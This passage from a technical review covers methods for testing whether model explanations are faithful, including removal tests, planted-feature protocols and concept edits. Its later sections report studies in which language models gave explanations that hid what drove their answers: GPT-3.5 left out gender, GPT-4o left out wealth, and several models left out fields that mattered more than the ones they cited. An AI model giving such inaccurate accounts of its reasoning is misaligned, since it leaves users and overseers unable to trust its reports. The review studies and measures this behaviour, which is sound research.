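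Suppose an analyst wants to know how much the list of names matters and hasn't thought about letter case. The analyst swaps "Paris" for an ordinary word such as "again", sees the score fall from 5 to −3, and attributes all 8 points to the list, although the swap also removed the capital. A model could also use a word's length, its ending, its position in the sentence or the punctuation mark before it, and the analyst might have missed any of these too. Achtibat and colleagues make a similar complaint about methods that test whether an image model responds to a particular concept. These methods require labelled examples of the concept, so they are less useful for discovering anything unexpected.

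Even with the right properties listed, the analyst must decide how to treat cues that occur together. Suppose that half the words in a sample are capitalised names on the list, the other half are neither capitalised nor listed, and the context never helps. The average score is 1 and "Paris" scores 5, which leaves 4 points to divide between the capital and the list. There are two common ways to calculate the Shapley values:

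- The interventional version changes each cue independently of the other. It gives 3 points to the capital and 1 to the list, in proportion to their weights in the formula.
- The observational version preserves the correlations in the data. Since either cue reveals the other in this sample, it gives them 2 points each.

In *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020), interventional values were the better guide to changing a model's prediction, while observational values recovered more of the truly relevant features in a gene-expression study with a sparse model. Interventional values are better suited to an audit. As *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) explains, observational values give some credit to an input merely because it correlates with one that the model uses, which makes them a poor measure of reliance. But interventional values depend on the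 model's output for combinations that the sample never contains, such as a listed name without a capital, so the worry about unfamiliar inputs applies to them too.

Achtibat and colleagues offer a method for finding properties without listing them first. It traces the contribution to an output back through individual channels, which are groups of units inside the network, and then collects the example images for which each channel contributed most. On a photograph of a Northern Flicker, a kind of woodpecker, an ordinary highlight mainly marked the head, with its black eye and red stripe, but didn't show whether colour or shape had mattered. The new method found channels that the researchers labelled "red spot", "black eyes" and "dots", and showed that the dotted plumage contributed most.

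This removes the need for a list, but a person still has to name each channel by looking at its examples, and Achtibat and colleagues describe their labels as subjective. If the examples for a channel in a name tagger were "Paris", "London" and "Smith", the channel could respond to capital letters or to names. Only examples like "Yesterday" or "paris" would show which, and a collection of edited news contains few lowercase names. The method is good at suggesting properties, which a controlled edit can then test.

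### A capital letter in "The"

Hao (2020) ran into this problem in *Attribution Analysis of Grammatical Dependencies in LSTMs*, which examines how a recurrent language model chooses between singular and plural verbs. For example, after "The surgeon in front of the ministers", the model should prefer "laughs" to "laugh". The standard test sentences were all in lower case, but the model's vocabulary distinguishes "The" from "the", so Hao capitalised the first letter of each sentence.

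Accuracy rose from 65% to 84% on sentences like the one about the surgeon, and from 68% to 87% on sentences like "The customer that hates the dancer laughs". Hao hypothesizes that the capital helps the model pick out the noun that is likely to be the subject, because "The" occurs almost only at the start of a sentence and "the" almost never occurs there.

The exceptions fit this hypothesis well. In "The mechanic said the manager laughs", the verb belongs to the second noun, so a cue that favours the first should lower accuracy. Accuracy on such sentences was 100% with a lower-case opening and 96% with a capital. This result also counts against the idea that lower-case openings merely confuse the model.

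Hao also computed word scores with layer-wise relevance propagation, a method that works backwards through the network and divides the output among the words in proportion to their contributions. "The" or "the" often scored about as high as the noun after it, or higher. Hao had not expected this, since the word is the same before singular and plural nouns. The scores picked out the word whose capital mattered, but they didn't show that the capital was the reason, and lower-case "the" later in the sentence scored high too. The evidence about the capital came from changing the letter case and measuring accuracy again.

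Mueller, Nicolai and colleagues (2020), in *Cross-Linguistic Syntactic Evaluation of Word Prediction Models*, made the same change in four languages, with a separate model for each. Average accuracy rose by six points in English, seven in French and one in Russian, and fell by one in German. Hao's hypothesis fits the larger gains in English and French, which use articles in similar ways, and the small one in Russian, which has no articles. Mueller and colleagues could not explain the German result, but noted that accuracy was already very high, at 90%. A second model, trained on all the languages together, started at 81% in German and gained five points. This suggests that the German-only model had little room to improve, so its result is weak evidence against the hypothesis. "A capital at the start of the sentence helps" describes some of these models much better than others, so an explanation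 has to specify which model it is about.

### Spurious and genuine features in the same terms

An explanation that correctly names the property a model uses still doesn't show whether the model should use it. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that better explanations will not change this. They are writing about scientists who train an accurate model, explain it, and treat the explanation as a discovery about the world. Reliability is tested by comparing the model's outputs with what happened, and faithfulness by comparing the explanation with the model. Neither comparison uses information about how the phenomenon works, so even together they cannot show that the model works the same way.

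A clear example comes from networks trained to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. Highlights showed that the networks used parts of the lungs, but also the edges of the image and the small markers that label the left or right side of the body. A test confirmed that the networks used the markers, since swapping a marker between a positive and a negative image changed the output far more than swapping a random patch of the same size. The markers predicted the diagnosis only because the positive and negative images came from different sources, and at new hospitals the networks lost about half their performance. Yet the highlights looked the same for the markers as for cloudy areas of lung. To tell the two apart, people had to know where the images came from and what radiologists look for.

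The toy tagger's attribution scores also don't show that the capital letter is the cue that will fail on speech transcripts.

More testing does not always help. Oh and Jin imagine a model that diagnoses patients from how they are positioned for the X-ray, where position and illness go together at every hospital anyone can test. A model that used the illness would then get the same test results as one that used the position. A sick patient positioned like a healthy one would separate them, but no such patient ever turns up, so someone has to know enough to create the case deliberately. This is easy for name taggers because any English speaker knows that lowercase "paris" is still the city, but that knowledge of language doesn't come from the tagger or its explanation.

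Oh and Jin say their argument still applies to a model built so that it can only work in the right way, because the designer must already have known what to rule out. The outside knowledge came in earlier. For example, a tagger that converts all its input to lower case can't rely on capitals, and a faithful explanation will never mention them. But the restriction covers only what the designer thought of, so the tagger might still depend on "Mr" before a name.

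A better reply for name taggers is that an auditor needs to know much less than a scientist. A labelled sample of the inputs the tagger is meant to handle would reveal the failure without any theory of what makes a word a name. Oh and Jin accept something similar, that a good record of predictions can be enough when prediction is the only aim. Their main point still holds, because the sample and its labels come from outside the model. But the auditor needs fairly ordinary information, mainly a description of where the tagger will be used and some labelled text from there.

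### The minimum to state

A faithful explanation of a model that depends on one surface feature has to state at least what the feature is, the direction and size of its effect, and the inputs for which this holds.

The explanation needs to name a specific property. "The word Paris" is too vague, as the three taggers with identical highlights showed, and even "capital letters" can be. It might be wrong for the network that missed "OHIO", because that network may have needed lower-case letters after the capital.

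A faithful explanation has to include the direction of a feature's effect, because "capitals matter" would also fit a tagger that treats a capital as evidence against a name. Some displays leave the direction out. For example, Hao's method gives positive and negative scores, but several of the main charts show only the size of the scores.

A faithful explanation has to say how much the model relies on the feature, using a stated scale and something to compare the amount with. "The tagger uses capitals, names and context" is true of the toy tagger, but it would lead most people to expect the tagger to rely on the three far more evenly than it does.

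The range of inputs an explanation covers is the easiest part to forget, because an explanation usually comes with a single example, which doesn't show that range. For the toy tagger, a complete statement might be: "A capital letter raises a word's score by 6, compared with 2 for a known name and 2 for a helpful context, and in normally capitalised text it is enough to get any word tagged." A reader can't tell from this which lower-case words the tagger will still find, but can at least see that the statement doesn't cover them.

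## Tests that remove, keep or edit parts of the input

Researchers usually test an explanation by changing the input and checking whether the output matches what the explanation implies. If a highlighted word mattered, the model's confidence should fall when researchers remove that word and mostly remain when they remove everything else.

### Removing or keeping what an explanation names

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, turned this idea into two measures for highlights on text. Let p(x) be the probability that the model gives to its original answer, and r the words that the explanation names. Then

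comprehensiveness = p(x) − p(x without r)

sufficiency = p(x) − p(r alone).

A faithful highlight should have a high comprehensiveness score but a low sufficiency score, since a small drop means that the highlighted words were nearly enough. Comprehensiveness assumes that nothing left in the input can substitute for the removed words, and sufficiency assumes that the model can still process a fragment normally. Both measures work for single cues as well as whole words, provided the cue can be removed by itself.

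In "She flew to Paris", all three of the toy tagger's cues favour a name.

| What the tagger receives | Score s | Probability | Tagged? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Paris" with its capital, a known name in a helpful context | 7 | 0.999 | Yes |
| The same word in lower case | 1 | 0.731 | Yes |
| The word masked, so that only the context helps | −1 | 0.269 | No |
| The capital as the only cue | 3 | 0.953 | Yes |

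For the capital, comprehensiveness is 0.999 − 0.731 = 0.268 and sufficiency is 0.999 − 0.953 = 0.046. The capital is therefore sufficient for the tag but not necessary, because the known name and the context are enough without it.

Masking the whole word gives a comprehensiveness of 0.730, which combines the effects of the capital letter and the name. These effects can't be separated in a unique way, because the split depends on which we remove first. If we put the word in lower case and then mask it, the capital letter accounts for 0.268 of the fall and the name for 0.462. If we first swap "Paris" for an unknown capitalised name and then mask that, the name accounts for only 0.006 and the capital letter for 0.724.

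Removal tests can also miss cues that back each other up. The tagger here gives "Paris" the same tag if we remove any one of the three cues, so a test that removed them one at a time and measured only changes in the tag would show no effect for any of them. *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework* (Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein, 2024) also counts changed predictions instead of falls in probability, but it repeats the count while removing more and more of the highest-ranked words, which eventually removes the backups too.

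*SAE-Audit* (2026) studies models that predict whether clinical trials will be completed. When the researchers deleted the passages that one language model, deepseek-v4-flash, had cited, it gave exactly the same probability as before for 37% of trial protocols. Those passages may have played no part in the prediction, or the rest of the protocol may have contained backup evidence that supported it equally well. Deleting only the cited passages doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

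The figures also need a baseline, because deleting almost any words will change a model's output, so DeYoung and colleagues ran the same tests on randomly chosen words. On film reviews they tested LIME, which fits a simple model to the outputs for many altered copies of an input. Removing the words that LIME ranked highest lowered the probability by 0.187 on average, compared with 0.058 for random words. Keeping only LIME's words lowered it by 0.093, compared with 0.330 for random words. Highlights based on attention did worse on a collection of sentence pairs, where keeping only the words with the most attention lowered the probability by 0.583, compared with 0.487 for random words.

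### Checking the scores as well as the selection

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency depend only on which parts an explanation names. An attribution also gives each part a number, and two other measures test the numbers. Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, proposed what researchers now call faithfulness correlation. The tester picks a subset size, draws many random subsets S of that size, and sets the features in each subset to a neutral baseline value. Then

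faithfulness correlation = correlation between (the sum of the attributions in S) and (the fall in the output when S is at its baseline).

Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, instead measured the error in the predicted change. If φ is the list of attributions, I is a change subtracted from the input, and f is the model's output, then

infidelity = average of [φ·I − (f(x) − f(x − I))]²,

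and lower is better. Here φ·I is the fall that the attributions predict and the rest is the fall that occurs. Faithfulness correlation assumes that the baseline really is neutral and that only the relative sizes of the attributions matter. Infidelity assumes that the effects of separate changes simply add up, and that the tester has chosen changes worth predicting.

The toy tagger shows how much these assumptions matter. If we remove its cues one at a time from "She flew to Paris" and record the score s, attributions of 6 for the capital, 2 for the name and 2 for the context predict every fall in s exactly, so the correlation is 1 and the infidelity is 0. If an explanation instead gives 2.1, 2 and 2, the correlation is still 1, because rescaling the attributions or adding a constant to all of them makes no difference when every subset has the same size. Infidelity, however, rises to (6 −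 2.1)²/3, or about 5.1. An auditor who used only the correlation would give a perfect score to an explanation in which the capital matters barely more than the other cues.

Infidelity has its own weakness, which is that the best attributions depend on how the tester changes the input. This appears when we use the tagger's probability instead of its score. If we remove one cue at a time, the best attributions are 0.268 for the capital and 0.006 for each of the others. If we remove two at a time, they are 0.707 and 0.023. The capital's attribution more than doubles, although the tagger and the sentence are the same. Yeh and colleagues derived the best attributions for any choice of changes and showed that several popular methods, including Shapley values, are each the best for some choice. So testers can't use infidelity to decide which method is most faithful until they have justified their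 changes.

### What an average over words hides

Lower-casing "Paris" in a helpful context leaves its tag in place. The same edit to an unknown name in an unhelpful context lowers its score from 0.953 to 0.047, and the name loses its tag. Reports usually average these drops over a test set, which can keep an auditor from seeing which names depend on capitalization.

In one imaginary sample of capitalised names, half the names have both other cues in their favour and half have neither. In another, 30% have both and 70% have one. Lower-casing the names reduces the average probability by 0.587 in both samples, but the tagger keeps 50% of the names in the first and only 30% in the second. No single name in either sample has a fall near 0.587.

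Like any figure for reliance, such an average depends on the mix of words, and *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (2022) lists dependence on the data among the fundamental properties of its faithfulness measures. It would be better to report the falls separately for names that were probably in the tagger's training data and names that probably weren't, along with the share of tags lost in each group. In software that blacks out personal data, names that lose their tags stay visible, even if the average is good.

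### Inputs that the model has never seen

Deleting or masking words produces text unlike anything in the model's training data. Earlier critics objected that the model's confidence might fall because the text is strange, not because information is missing. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, thought this argument too weak. They point out that, for one trained model, it is clear enough that replacing part of the input caused the fall, and that a model trained on such inputs would be a different model.

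Hase and colleagues argue that people expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from its data. But the data do not determine how a model responds to text unlike anything in them, so the response depends heavily on things like the network's random initial weights. The paper's example is an imagined model trained to classify the sentiment of single words. Masking the word always leaves a lone mask symbol, which never occurred in training, so every importance score for this model depends on its output for that symbol.

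The same thing could happen with name taggers. Suppose two training runs produce taggers with identical outputs on every real sentence, with or without capitals, but one gives a masked word a probability of 0.1 of being a name and the other gives it 0.6. If both give "Paris" 0.99, the comprehensiveness of "Paris" is 0.89 for the first tagger and 0.39 for the second, although no user would notice a difference between them.

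Hase and colleagues compared five ways of removing words: deleting them, replacing them with a mask symbol, setting their vectors to zero, blocking the network's attention to them, and averaging the model's predictions over plausible substitutes. They removed the same random words with each method and took a smaller loss of accuracy as a sign that the altered text was less unusual for the model. The mask symbol and blocked attention did best. Averaging over substitutes often lowered accuracy by over ten points more than the best method, which is surprising because plausible words should produce the most natural text.

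Hase and colleagues made inputs with missing words less unusual for the model by also training it on a copy of each example with the same label but most of the words removed. This lowered ordinary accuracy by an average of 0.7 points over six datasets and raised accuracy on inputs with missing words by up to 22.9 points. On a set of yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia passages, the best highlights found by random search had a comprehensiveness of 55.8 points for ordinary models and 31.6 for the retrained ones. They think the ordinary models' higher scores partly reflect how easily odd inputs push a model's confidence to one extreme or the other.

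The remedy suits people who are about to train a model. It is of little use to an auditor of a finished tagger, because the retrained version is a different network and may use different cues. Two other proposals have a similar limitation. ROAR retrains the model after removing the features that explanations rank highest, and so judges large sets of explanations together. EVAL-X trains a separate evaluation model, which may not behave like the one under audit.

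More recent tests often replace part of the input with another realistic value instead of leaving a gap. In *Necessary or Sufficient?*, Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) asked language models to choose a financial adviser for a client described by 18 fields, such as age and income. They tested whether a field mattered by changing it to a very different but valid value, because writing "unknown" would have shown that information was missing, which might itself have changed the recommendation. They tried both methods on two Claude models. Changing the field that a model had cited first altered its choice 61.5% of the time, and blanking that field did so 53.1% of the time. With both methods, the rate was lower for the field cited second and lower again for the third, so the type of edit affected the rates but not their order.

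### Why the criteria disagree

Even with a perfect way to remove parts of the input, the measures can rank explanations differently. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega prove this in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026). They built a small model with four features and compared three explanations of the same output, 20.

| Explanation's two top features | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
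|---|---|---|---|
| First and second | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| Second and third | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| Third and fourth | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each explanation wins on one measure. None of these figures contains any error or noise, so more careful measurement wouldn't remove the disagreement.

Shanklin and colleagues trace it to ambiguity in the explanations. Highlighting a word could mean that the output depends on it, or that the word is enough to produce the output. One can be true when the other is false, as with the capital in "She flew to Paris". Evaluators make the claim precise by choosing which altered inputs to compare with the original, which responses support the explanation, and how to combine the results.

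They advise people to justify those choices by what the explanation is for, and to report the justification with the score. Their example is the notice American lenders must send when they refuse credit, which has to give the principal reasons. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo had proposed using Shapley values to pick those reasons. Suppose that a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together add 4 to an applicant's risk score, but neither adds anything alone. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The Shapley method splits the 4 into 2 and 2, so a notice with room for two reasons names the missed payments and the inquiries. Yet correcting either the history or the heavy use would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either reason on the notice. If the lender's record of credit use were wrong, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check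 it.

Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone can also mislead. If a penalty applies when either of two factors is bad, correcting one leaves the penalty in place, so neither factor appears to have any effect. The same happens with "Paris" in the toy tagger, where no single cue is necessary. Shanklin and colleagues don't settle how credit notices should treat such joint effects. Their advice rules out choosing whichever measure gives the best score, but it doesn't identify a single correct one.

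### Editing the case instead of deleting the word

The claim about a name tagger that most needs checking is that it finds names because of their capitals and will miss names written without them. This makes the three choices fairly easy. The test should put the same text in lower case, check whether the tag disappears, and report results separately for names with and without other cues.

Deletion is a poor test of this claim because it removes the name along with the capital letter. Changing the case preserves the name, its meaning and its correct label.

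An edit can also test whether the capital is sufficient. If the tester capitalises an ordinary word and the tagger wrongly tags it, the capital was enough. The input is still a complete sentence with one odd letter, whereas the usual sufficiency test gives the tagger a single word surrounded by blanks.

Lower-case text is also unfamiliar to a tagger trained on edited news, so the argument of Hase and colleagues still partly applies. The unexplained result of Kuster and colleagues suggests that training details can greatly affect how a tagger handles such text. But people do give taggers lower-case transcripts and search queries, unlike sentences full of mask symbols, so an auditor needs to know how the tagger behaves on lower-case text even if that behaviour is partly an accident of training. To attribute the failure to the missing capitals rather than to the unfamiliarity of the text, the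 auditor still needs a control edit that is equally unfamiliar.

Making the lower-case text familiar to the model first, by training it on lower-case copies, would not help either. Mayhew and colleagues repaired their tagger that way, so the training would remove the dependence the tester is trying to measure.

The tester also has to decide how much text to change. Lower-casing one name in an otherwise normal sentence isolates the effect of that name's capital, but such a mixture is rare in both newspapers and transcripts. Lower-casing everything matches a transcript, but also removes other capitals that a real tagger may use. Both tests are worth running, because if the tagger misses the name only when the whole sentence is in lower case, the name's own capital can't be the full explanation.

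Masking is still useful as a first step. If masking a word hardly changes its neighbour's tag, for instance, there is little reason to test that word's capital separately, unless the neighbour has other cues that could produce the same tag on their own.

### Testing what a written explanation claims

A written explanation refers to concepts such as a patient's symptoms or a candidate's age, which may take up several phrases in the input, and it has no highlighted words to delete. *Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) tests these explanations by editing whole concepts and comparing each concept's effect with its influence according to the explanation.

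A second language model first lists the concepts in a question and suggests other values for each. It then rewrites the question with one concept changed or removed and everything else the same. The model under test answers each version 50 times. The causal effect of a concept is the difference between the answers before and after the edit, measured as a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ. The claimed effect is the share of explanations that present the concept as an influence. Faithfulness is the correlation between the two:

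F = correlation of (causal effects) with (claimed effects), over the concepts in the question.

For the toy tagger and "She flew to Paris", the causal effects are about 1.30 for the capital letter and 0.008 each for the name and the context. Suppose the tagger's written explanation is always "This is a name because Paris is the capital of France", which cites only the name. The claimed effects are 0 for the capital letter, 1 for the name and 0 for the context, so F is −0.5. An explanation that always cited only the capital letter would score 1.

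In one example, Matton and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 to choose between a man and a woman for a nursing job. It preferred the woman 74% of the time. When they swapped the candidates' genders, so that the woman had the man's original age and skills and vice versa, it still preferred the woman 70% of the time. Its explanations cited age and skills but never gender. Reading them would not have revealed gender's influence, because each explanation was reasonable by itself.

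Matton and colleagues also tested three models from 2023 and 2024 on 30 questions meant to elicit social bias. The average F was 0.75 for GPT-3.5, 0.62 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.56 for GPT-4o, though with so few questions the margins of error overlap widely. One question describes a rich man and a low-income man at a bake sale and asks which is incompetent. GPT-4o nearly always answered that it couldn't tell. Its explanations always cited what the men were doing, which had a causal effect of 0.03, and never their wealth, which had an effect of 0.64. When the question left out their wealth, GPT-4o often picked the man who was asking for help. Matton and colleagues suggest that safety training made the model avoid choosing when social groups come up, and that its explanations left this out.

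The method has two weaknesses for surface features. F is a correlation, so it ignores the absolute size of the effects, just as faithfulness correlation does. The test also covers only the concepts that the second model lists, which are things like "the candidates' ages" and might never include letter case, the length of the question or the order of the options. A tester who suspects one of these can add it by hand, and can edit letter case with a line of code. Matton and colleagues also acknowledge that the second model sometimes makes mistakes, and that their method can fail when concepts are correlated.

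Pawar and colleagues avoided the problem of listing concepts by giving the model a fixed list of fields and asking for the three that influenced it most. They scored each field's necessity, the share of trials in which changing it changed the answer, and its sufficiency, the share in which the answer survived when they masked all the other fields. (In the toy tagger the capital's sufficiency is 1 for every capitalised word, but its necessity is 0 in "She flew to Paris" and 1 for an unknown name without context.)

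Eight Claude, GPT and Gemini models gave explanations that were informative but incomplete. When the models chose financial advisers, at least one uncited field had a higher necessity score than the weakest cited one in 57.6% of responses. When they rated the risk of a prompt, the figure was 25.8%. The difference is partly because a client had 18 fields, while a prompt had at most four kinds of risk, so the adviser task had more uncited fields that could outscore a cited one. Each score also rests on only three trials, so some of the reversals could be chance. The averages for the adviser task are better evidence. The strongest uncited field had an average necessity of 0.698, compared with 0.583 and 0.482 for the second and third of the three cited fields.

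When an explanation omits something, one response is to stop the model from using it. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (Luo, Nahian and colleagues, 2026) calls an explanation incomplete if it omits something that influenced the answer and unsound if it cites something that didn't. To address incompleteness, its method gets an answer and an explanation from the model, deletes from the question every concept that the explanation doesn't cite as an influence, and asks the model again in a fresh conversation.

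They tested it on multiple-choice questions that included a hint, such as a remark that the user liked one of the options. The correlation between causal and claimed effects rose from 0.27 to 0.87 for Qwen3.5-9B and from 0.34 to 0.92 for Gemma-4-12B. The gains on questions about social stereotypes were smaller and less certain. Qwen3.5-9B hardly improved there because its explanations cited different concepts each time it answered, so the method kept deleting different things.

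This works well when the omitted influence is unwanted, like a hint or a candidate's gender. Capital letters are a harder case. They can't be deleted, since every letter is either upper or lower case, so the nearest equivalent is to lower-case the text. If the toy tagger's explanation credited only names and context, the method would lower-case the sentence and run the tagger again. The tagger would still tag "paris" in "she flew to paris", and the explanation would now be complete. But the tagger would miss an unknown name without helpful context, which it had tagged correctly before.

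## Tests with a planted feature and a known answer

Researchers can choose beforehand which feature a model will use. They train the model on data with an inserted feature that determines the label, confirm that the model depends on that feature, and then check whether an explanation finds it. This avoids much of the inference required in removal tests, where researchers infer what a model uses from how it reacts to altered inputs.

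### Six steps and two checks

Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, developed a protocol of this kind for text classifiers. To show why one was needed, they compared four common attribution methods on the same BERT prediction about a film review. One method gave "eastwood" the highest score of any word, two gave it the lowest, and the fourth put it in the middle. A developer who suspected the model of relying on people's names could not have told from these scores whether it did.

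The protocol has six steps:

1. Choose a kind of feature, such as a single token whose presence determines the label.
2. Take copies of real examples, insert the feature at random positions and set the labels by the rule. Add these to the original training data, and make a separate test set in which every example contains the feature.
3. Train one model on the mixed data and another of the same design on the original data. They should do about equally well on ordinary examples.
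4. Measure both models' accuracy on the test set with the feature.
5. Have each explanation method rank the tokens in those test examples by importance.
6. Compare the top of each ranking with the planted tokens.

In the fourth step, the model trained on the mixed data should score close to 100%, which confirms that it learned the rule. The other model should score 50%, or chance, which confirms that nothing else in the text predicts the label. In the experiments, the first kind of model always scored at least 99.7% and the second kind scored 50%, so there is little doubt about which tokens mattered.

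Bastings and colleagues used two made-up tokens, "#0" and "#1", and three rules for how they determine the label. In the simplest rule, either token determines the label by itself. In the second, either token determines the label only if a third special token is also present. In the third, both tokens are present and whichever comes first determines the label. For the last two rules, they also put single special tokens into ordinary examples without changing the label, so that the tokens wouldn't appear only in synthetic text.

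They scored the rankings in two ways. If the rule involves k tokens, then

precision at k = average of (planted tokens among the top k) / k,

and the mean rank is the average position of the lowest-ranked planted token. If the planted tokens come 1st and 13th, precision at 2 is 0.5 and the rank is 13.

Two of the methods use the gradient, which measures how fast the output changes as a token's vector changes. The gradient has one number for each dimension of the token's vector, so each method reduces it to a single score. Gradient length uses the length of the gradient vector. Gradient-times-input multiplies each number in the gradient by the matching number in the token's vector and adds the results. The table gives the range of precision over three datasets for BERT and for an LSTM, an older recurrent network.

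| Method and model | Single token | Token in context | Ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient length, BERT | 0.99 | 0.87–0.99 | 0.96–1.00 |
| Gradient length, LSTM | 0.37–1.00 | 0.50–0.54 | 0.51–0.56 |
| Gradient-times-input, BERT | 0.29–0.59 | 0.35–0.58 | 0.31–0.50 |
| Gradient-times-input, LSTM | 1.00 | 0.35–0.76 | 0.81–0.92 |
| LIME (best version), BERT | 0.98–1.00 | 0.59–0.88 | 0.71–0.78 |

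Gradient length reached a precision of 0.99 or more on seven of the nine BERT datasets, although some researchers had dismissed it because it can't give negative scores. Averaging the gradient's numbers on BERT instead of taking the length cut precision to between 0.34 and 0.46. On the LSTM, gradient length usually found only one of the two planted tokens. Gradient-times-input was perfect on the LSTM with single tokens, but it did worse on the two-token rules and was poor throughout on BERT.

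Each result comes from a single training run of a model that few people would now choose. The results still rule out the idea that one attribution method is faithful in general.

### Making the planted feature unavoidable

A model may not rely on a planted feature even if that feature predicts the label perfectly. In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2022) found this problem in an earlier test, where the background of each photograph matched its label, dog or bird. The test counted an explanation as correct only if it highlighted the background. When they trained a model on the same data, it did well on the background alone, but also on the animal alone. An explanation that highlighted the animal could therefore have been correct and still failed the test.

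One way to make a model rely on the planted feature is to weaken the link between the label and everything else in the input. The test keeps each original label with probability r, flips it otherwise, and then inserts the feature according to the new label. Without the planted feature, no model's expected accuracy can exceed the larger of r and 1 − r. At r = 0.5 that limit is 50%, so a model that scores 95% must be using the feature. The absence of a feature also counts as evidence the model can use. If only one class has a watermark, a model can recognise the other class by the empty corner, so an explanation that highlights that corner is correct.

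For images, they trained 100 models to separate similar bird species with random labels. The planted feature was a watermark, blurring, noise, or a change of brightness or hue. Seventy models passed 95% accuracy, and a good explanation of these models would put nearly all its attribution inside the altered region. None of the five methods did so consistently. The best, SHAP, which estimates Shapley values, put 69% of its attribution in altered regions that covered 40% of the image on average. SHAP did better when the watermark was more conspicuous, but auditors most need help with features that are hard to see.

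For text, Zhou and colleagues gave beer reviews random labels, then changed every article to "the" in reviews labelled positive and "a" in those labelled negative. A recurrent network with attention scored over 97%. Articles made up 7.9% of the words and received 8.6% of the attention. The network processes the whole review in both directions before it assigns attention, so the vector for a neighbouring word may already have contained information about the article. That could explain why articles received so little attention, but it wouldn't help someone using the attention highlights to find the cue.

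They also tested systems that first select words and then predict only from those words. These systems nearly always selected articles. In a harder version, the label determined the articles in only one half of each review, and the articles in the other half were arbitrary. The systems then also selected some of the arbitrary articles, which would lead a reader to think those articles had affected the prediction.

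Zhou and colleagues advise developers to do a "dry run" before an audit by training a model that has to use a known feature and testing their explanation methods on it.

### Highlights on a watermark the model doesn't need

In a well-known case from 2019, an attribution method highlighted a photographer's watermark in pictures of horses, and researchers found that the watermark was much more common in that class. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) asked whether such an apparently successful highlight depends on what the model has learned.

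One study put a translucent watermark on photographs of cats and dogs. In one training set, the watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats. In a second, it appeared on half of each, and in a third, on none. The study measured performance with AUROC, the probability that the model ranks a random dog above a random cat. It also measured the importance per pixel of the watermarked area, relative to the whole image.

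| Watermark in training | AUROC, watermark predicts class | AUROC, watermark balanced | AUROC, no watermark | Relative importance of a visible watermark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly on dogs | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 | About 2 |
| On half of each class | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 | About 2 |
| Never present | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 | About 2 or higher |

The first model clearly relied on the watermark, since it lost 13 points when the watermark stopped predicting the class, while the second lost nothing. Yet all five attribution methods gave the watermark about twice the average importance in both models. Whether a test image had a watermark explained 45% to 67% of the variation in importance, compared with 2% or 3% for whether the watermark had predicted the class in training. A simple edge filter, which doesn't use the model, produced similar pictures.

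Clark and colleagues then reversed the colour code, so that high numbers meant dark pixels instead of bright ones. The images looked the same and the models were about as accurate, but for two of the methods the watermark now lowered the importance of its area.

The highlights barely differed between the first model and the second, so they would do little to help an auditor tell the two apart. They may still reflect a real effect of the watermark. The third model, trained without watermarks, did slightly worse on watermarked images, and the balanced model may have had to process the watermark in order to ignore it.

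A highlighted watermark is strong evidence that a classifier relies on it only if the method rarely highlights the watermark in classifiers that don't. Suppose one in ten classifiers relies on the watermark, and the method highlights it in 95% of those. If the method also highlights it in 5% of the other classifiers, a highlight raises the probability of reliance from 10% to 68%. If it does so in 90% of them, the probability rises only to 10.5%. Measuring this false-positive rate requires control models that don't use the feature.

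Bastings and colleagues already include a model that never learned the rule, but they use it only to check accuracy. A method that highlighted every token that isn't an English word would score perfectly on their single-token test without using the model. The methods they tested differed too much for all of them to be doing this, but a high score alone doesn't rule it out for any one of them. The best control would be a model trained on data with the same tokens inserted at random with respect to the label, as in the balanced watermark set. A model trained without the feature is a worse control because the feature's novelty may affect the highlighting. In the watermark study, explanations of such models generally gave the watermark more importance than explanations of the other models did.

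### Preferences of the methods themselves

Attribution methods can also favour certain positions or words when no feature predicts the label. Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, trained BERT and the newer ModernBERT on random strings of 20 tokens, such as full stops and commas, with random labels. The classifiers performed at chance, so an unbiased method should rank each position as the most important equally often.

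They measured the departure from this with the Jensen–Shannon distance, which ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1. For ModernBERT on full stops and commas, the distance was 0.07 for LIME and 0.66 for the plain gradient, which strongly favoured the start of the string. ModernBERT usually had less position bias than BERT but more bias towards particular tokens.

A classifier that has learned nothing useful still produces outputs, and those outputs might really depend on the first token. Kamp and colleagues argue that if they did, every explanation method should show the same preference on the same model. The methods show different preferences, so at least some of the bias must come from the methods. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency were close to zero for all six methods, so neither measure would have revealed the problem with the plain gradient.

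Bastings and colleagues inserted their tokens at random positions, and a method from the same family still found nearly all of them on BERT. Presumably a rule that always holds produces a signal strong enough to outweigh such a bias, but a weaker natural cue might not.

Tan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Merely Justifying Results ex Post Facto?*, suspected that explanations are sometimes constructed backwards from the model's output. They planted a feature only at test time. For example, they trained a classifier to detect sentences containing "apple" or "banana", then added "peach" to 95% of the test sentences that contained either word. Nothing in its training taught the model to use "peach", but the word now correlated with its positive outputs.

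They combined two quantities into an inversion score,

√((R² + (1 − F)²) / 2),

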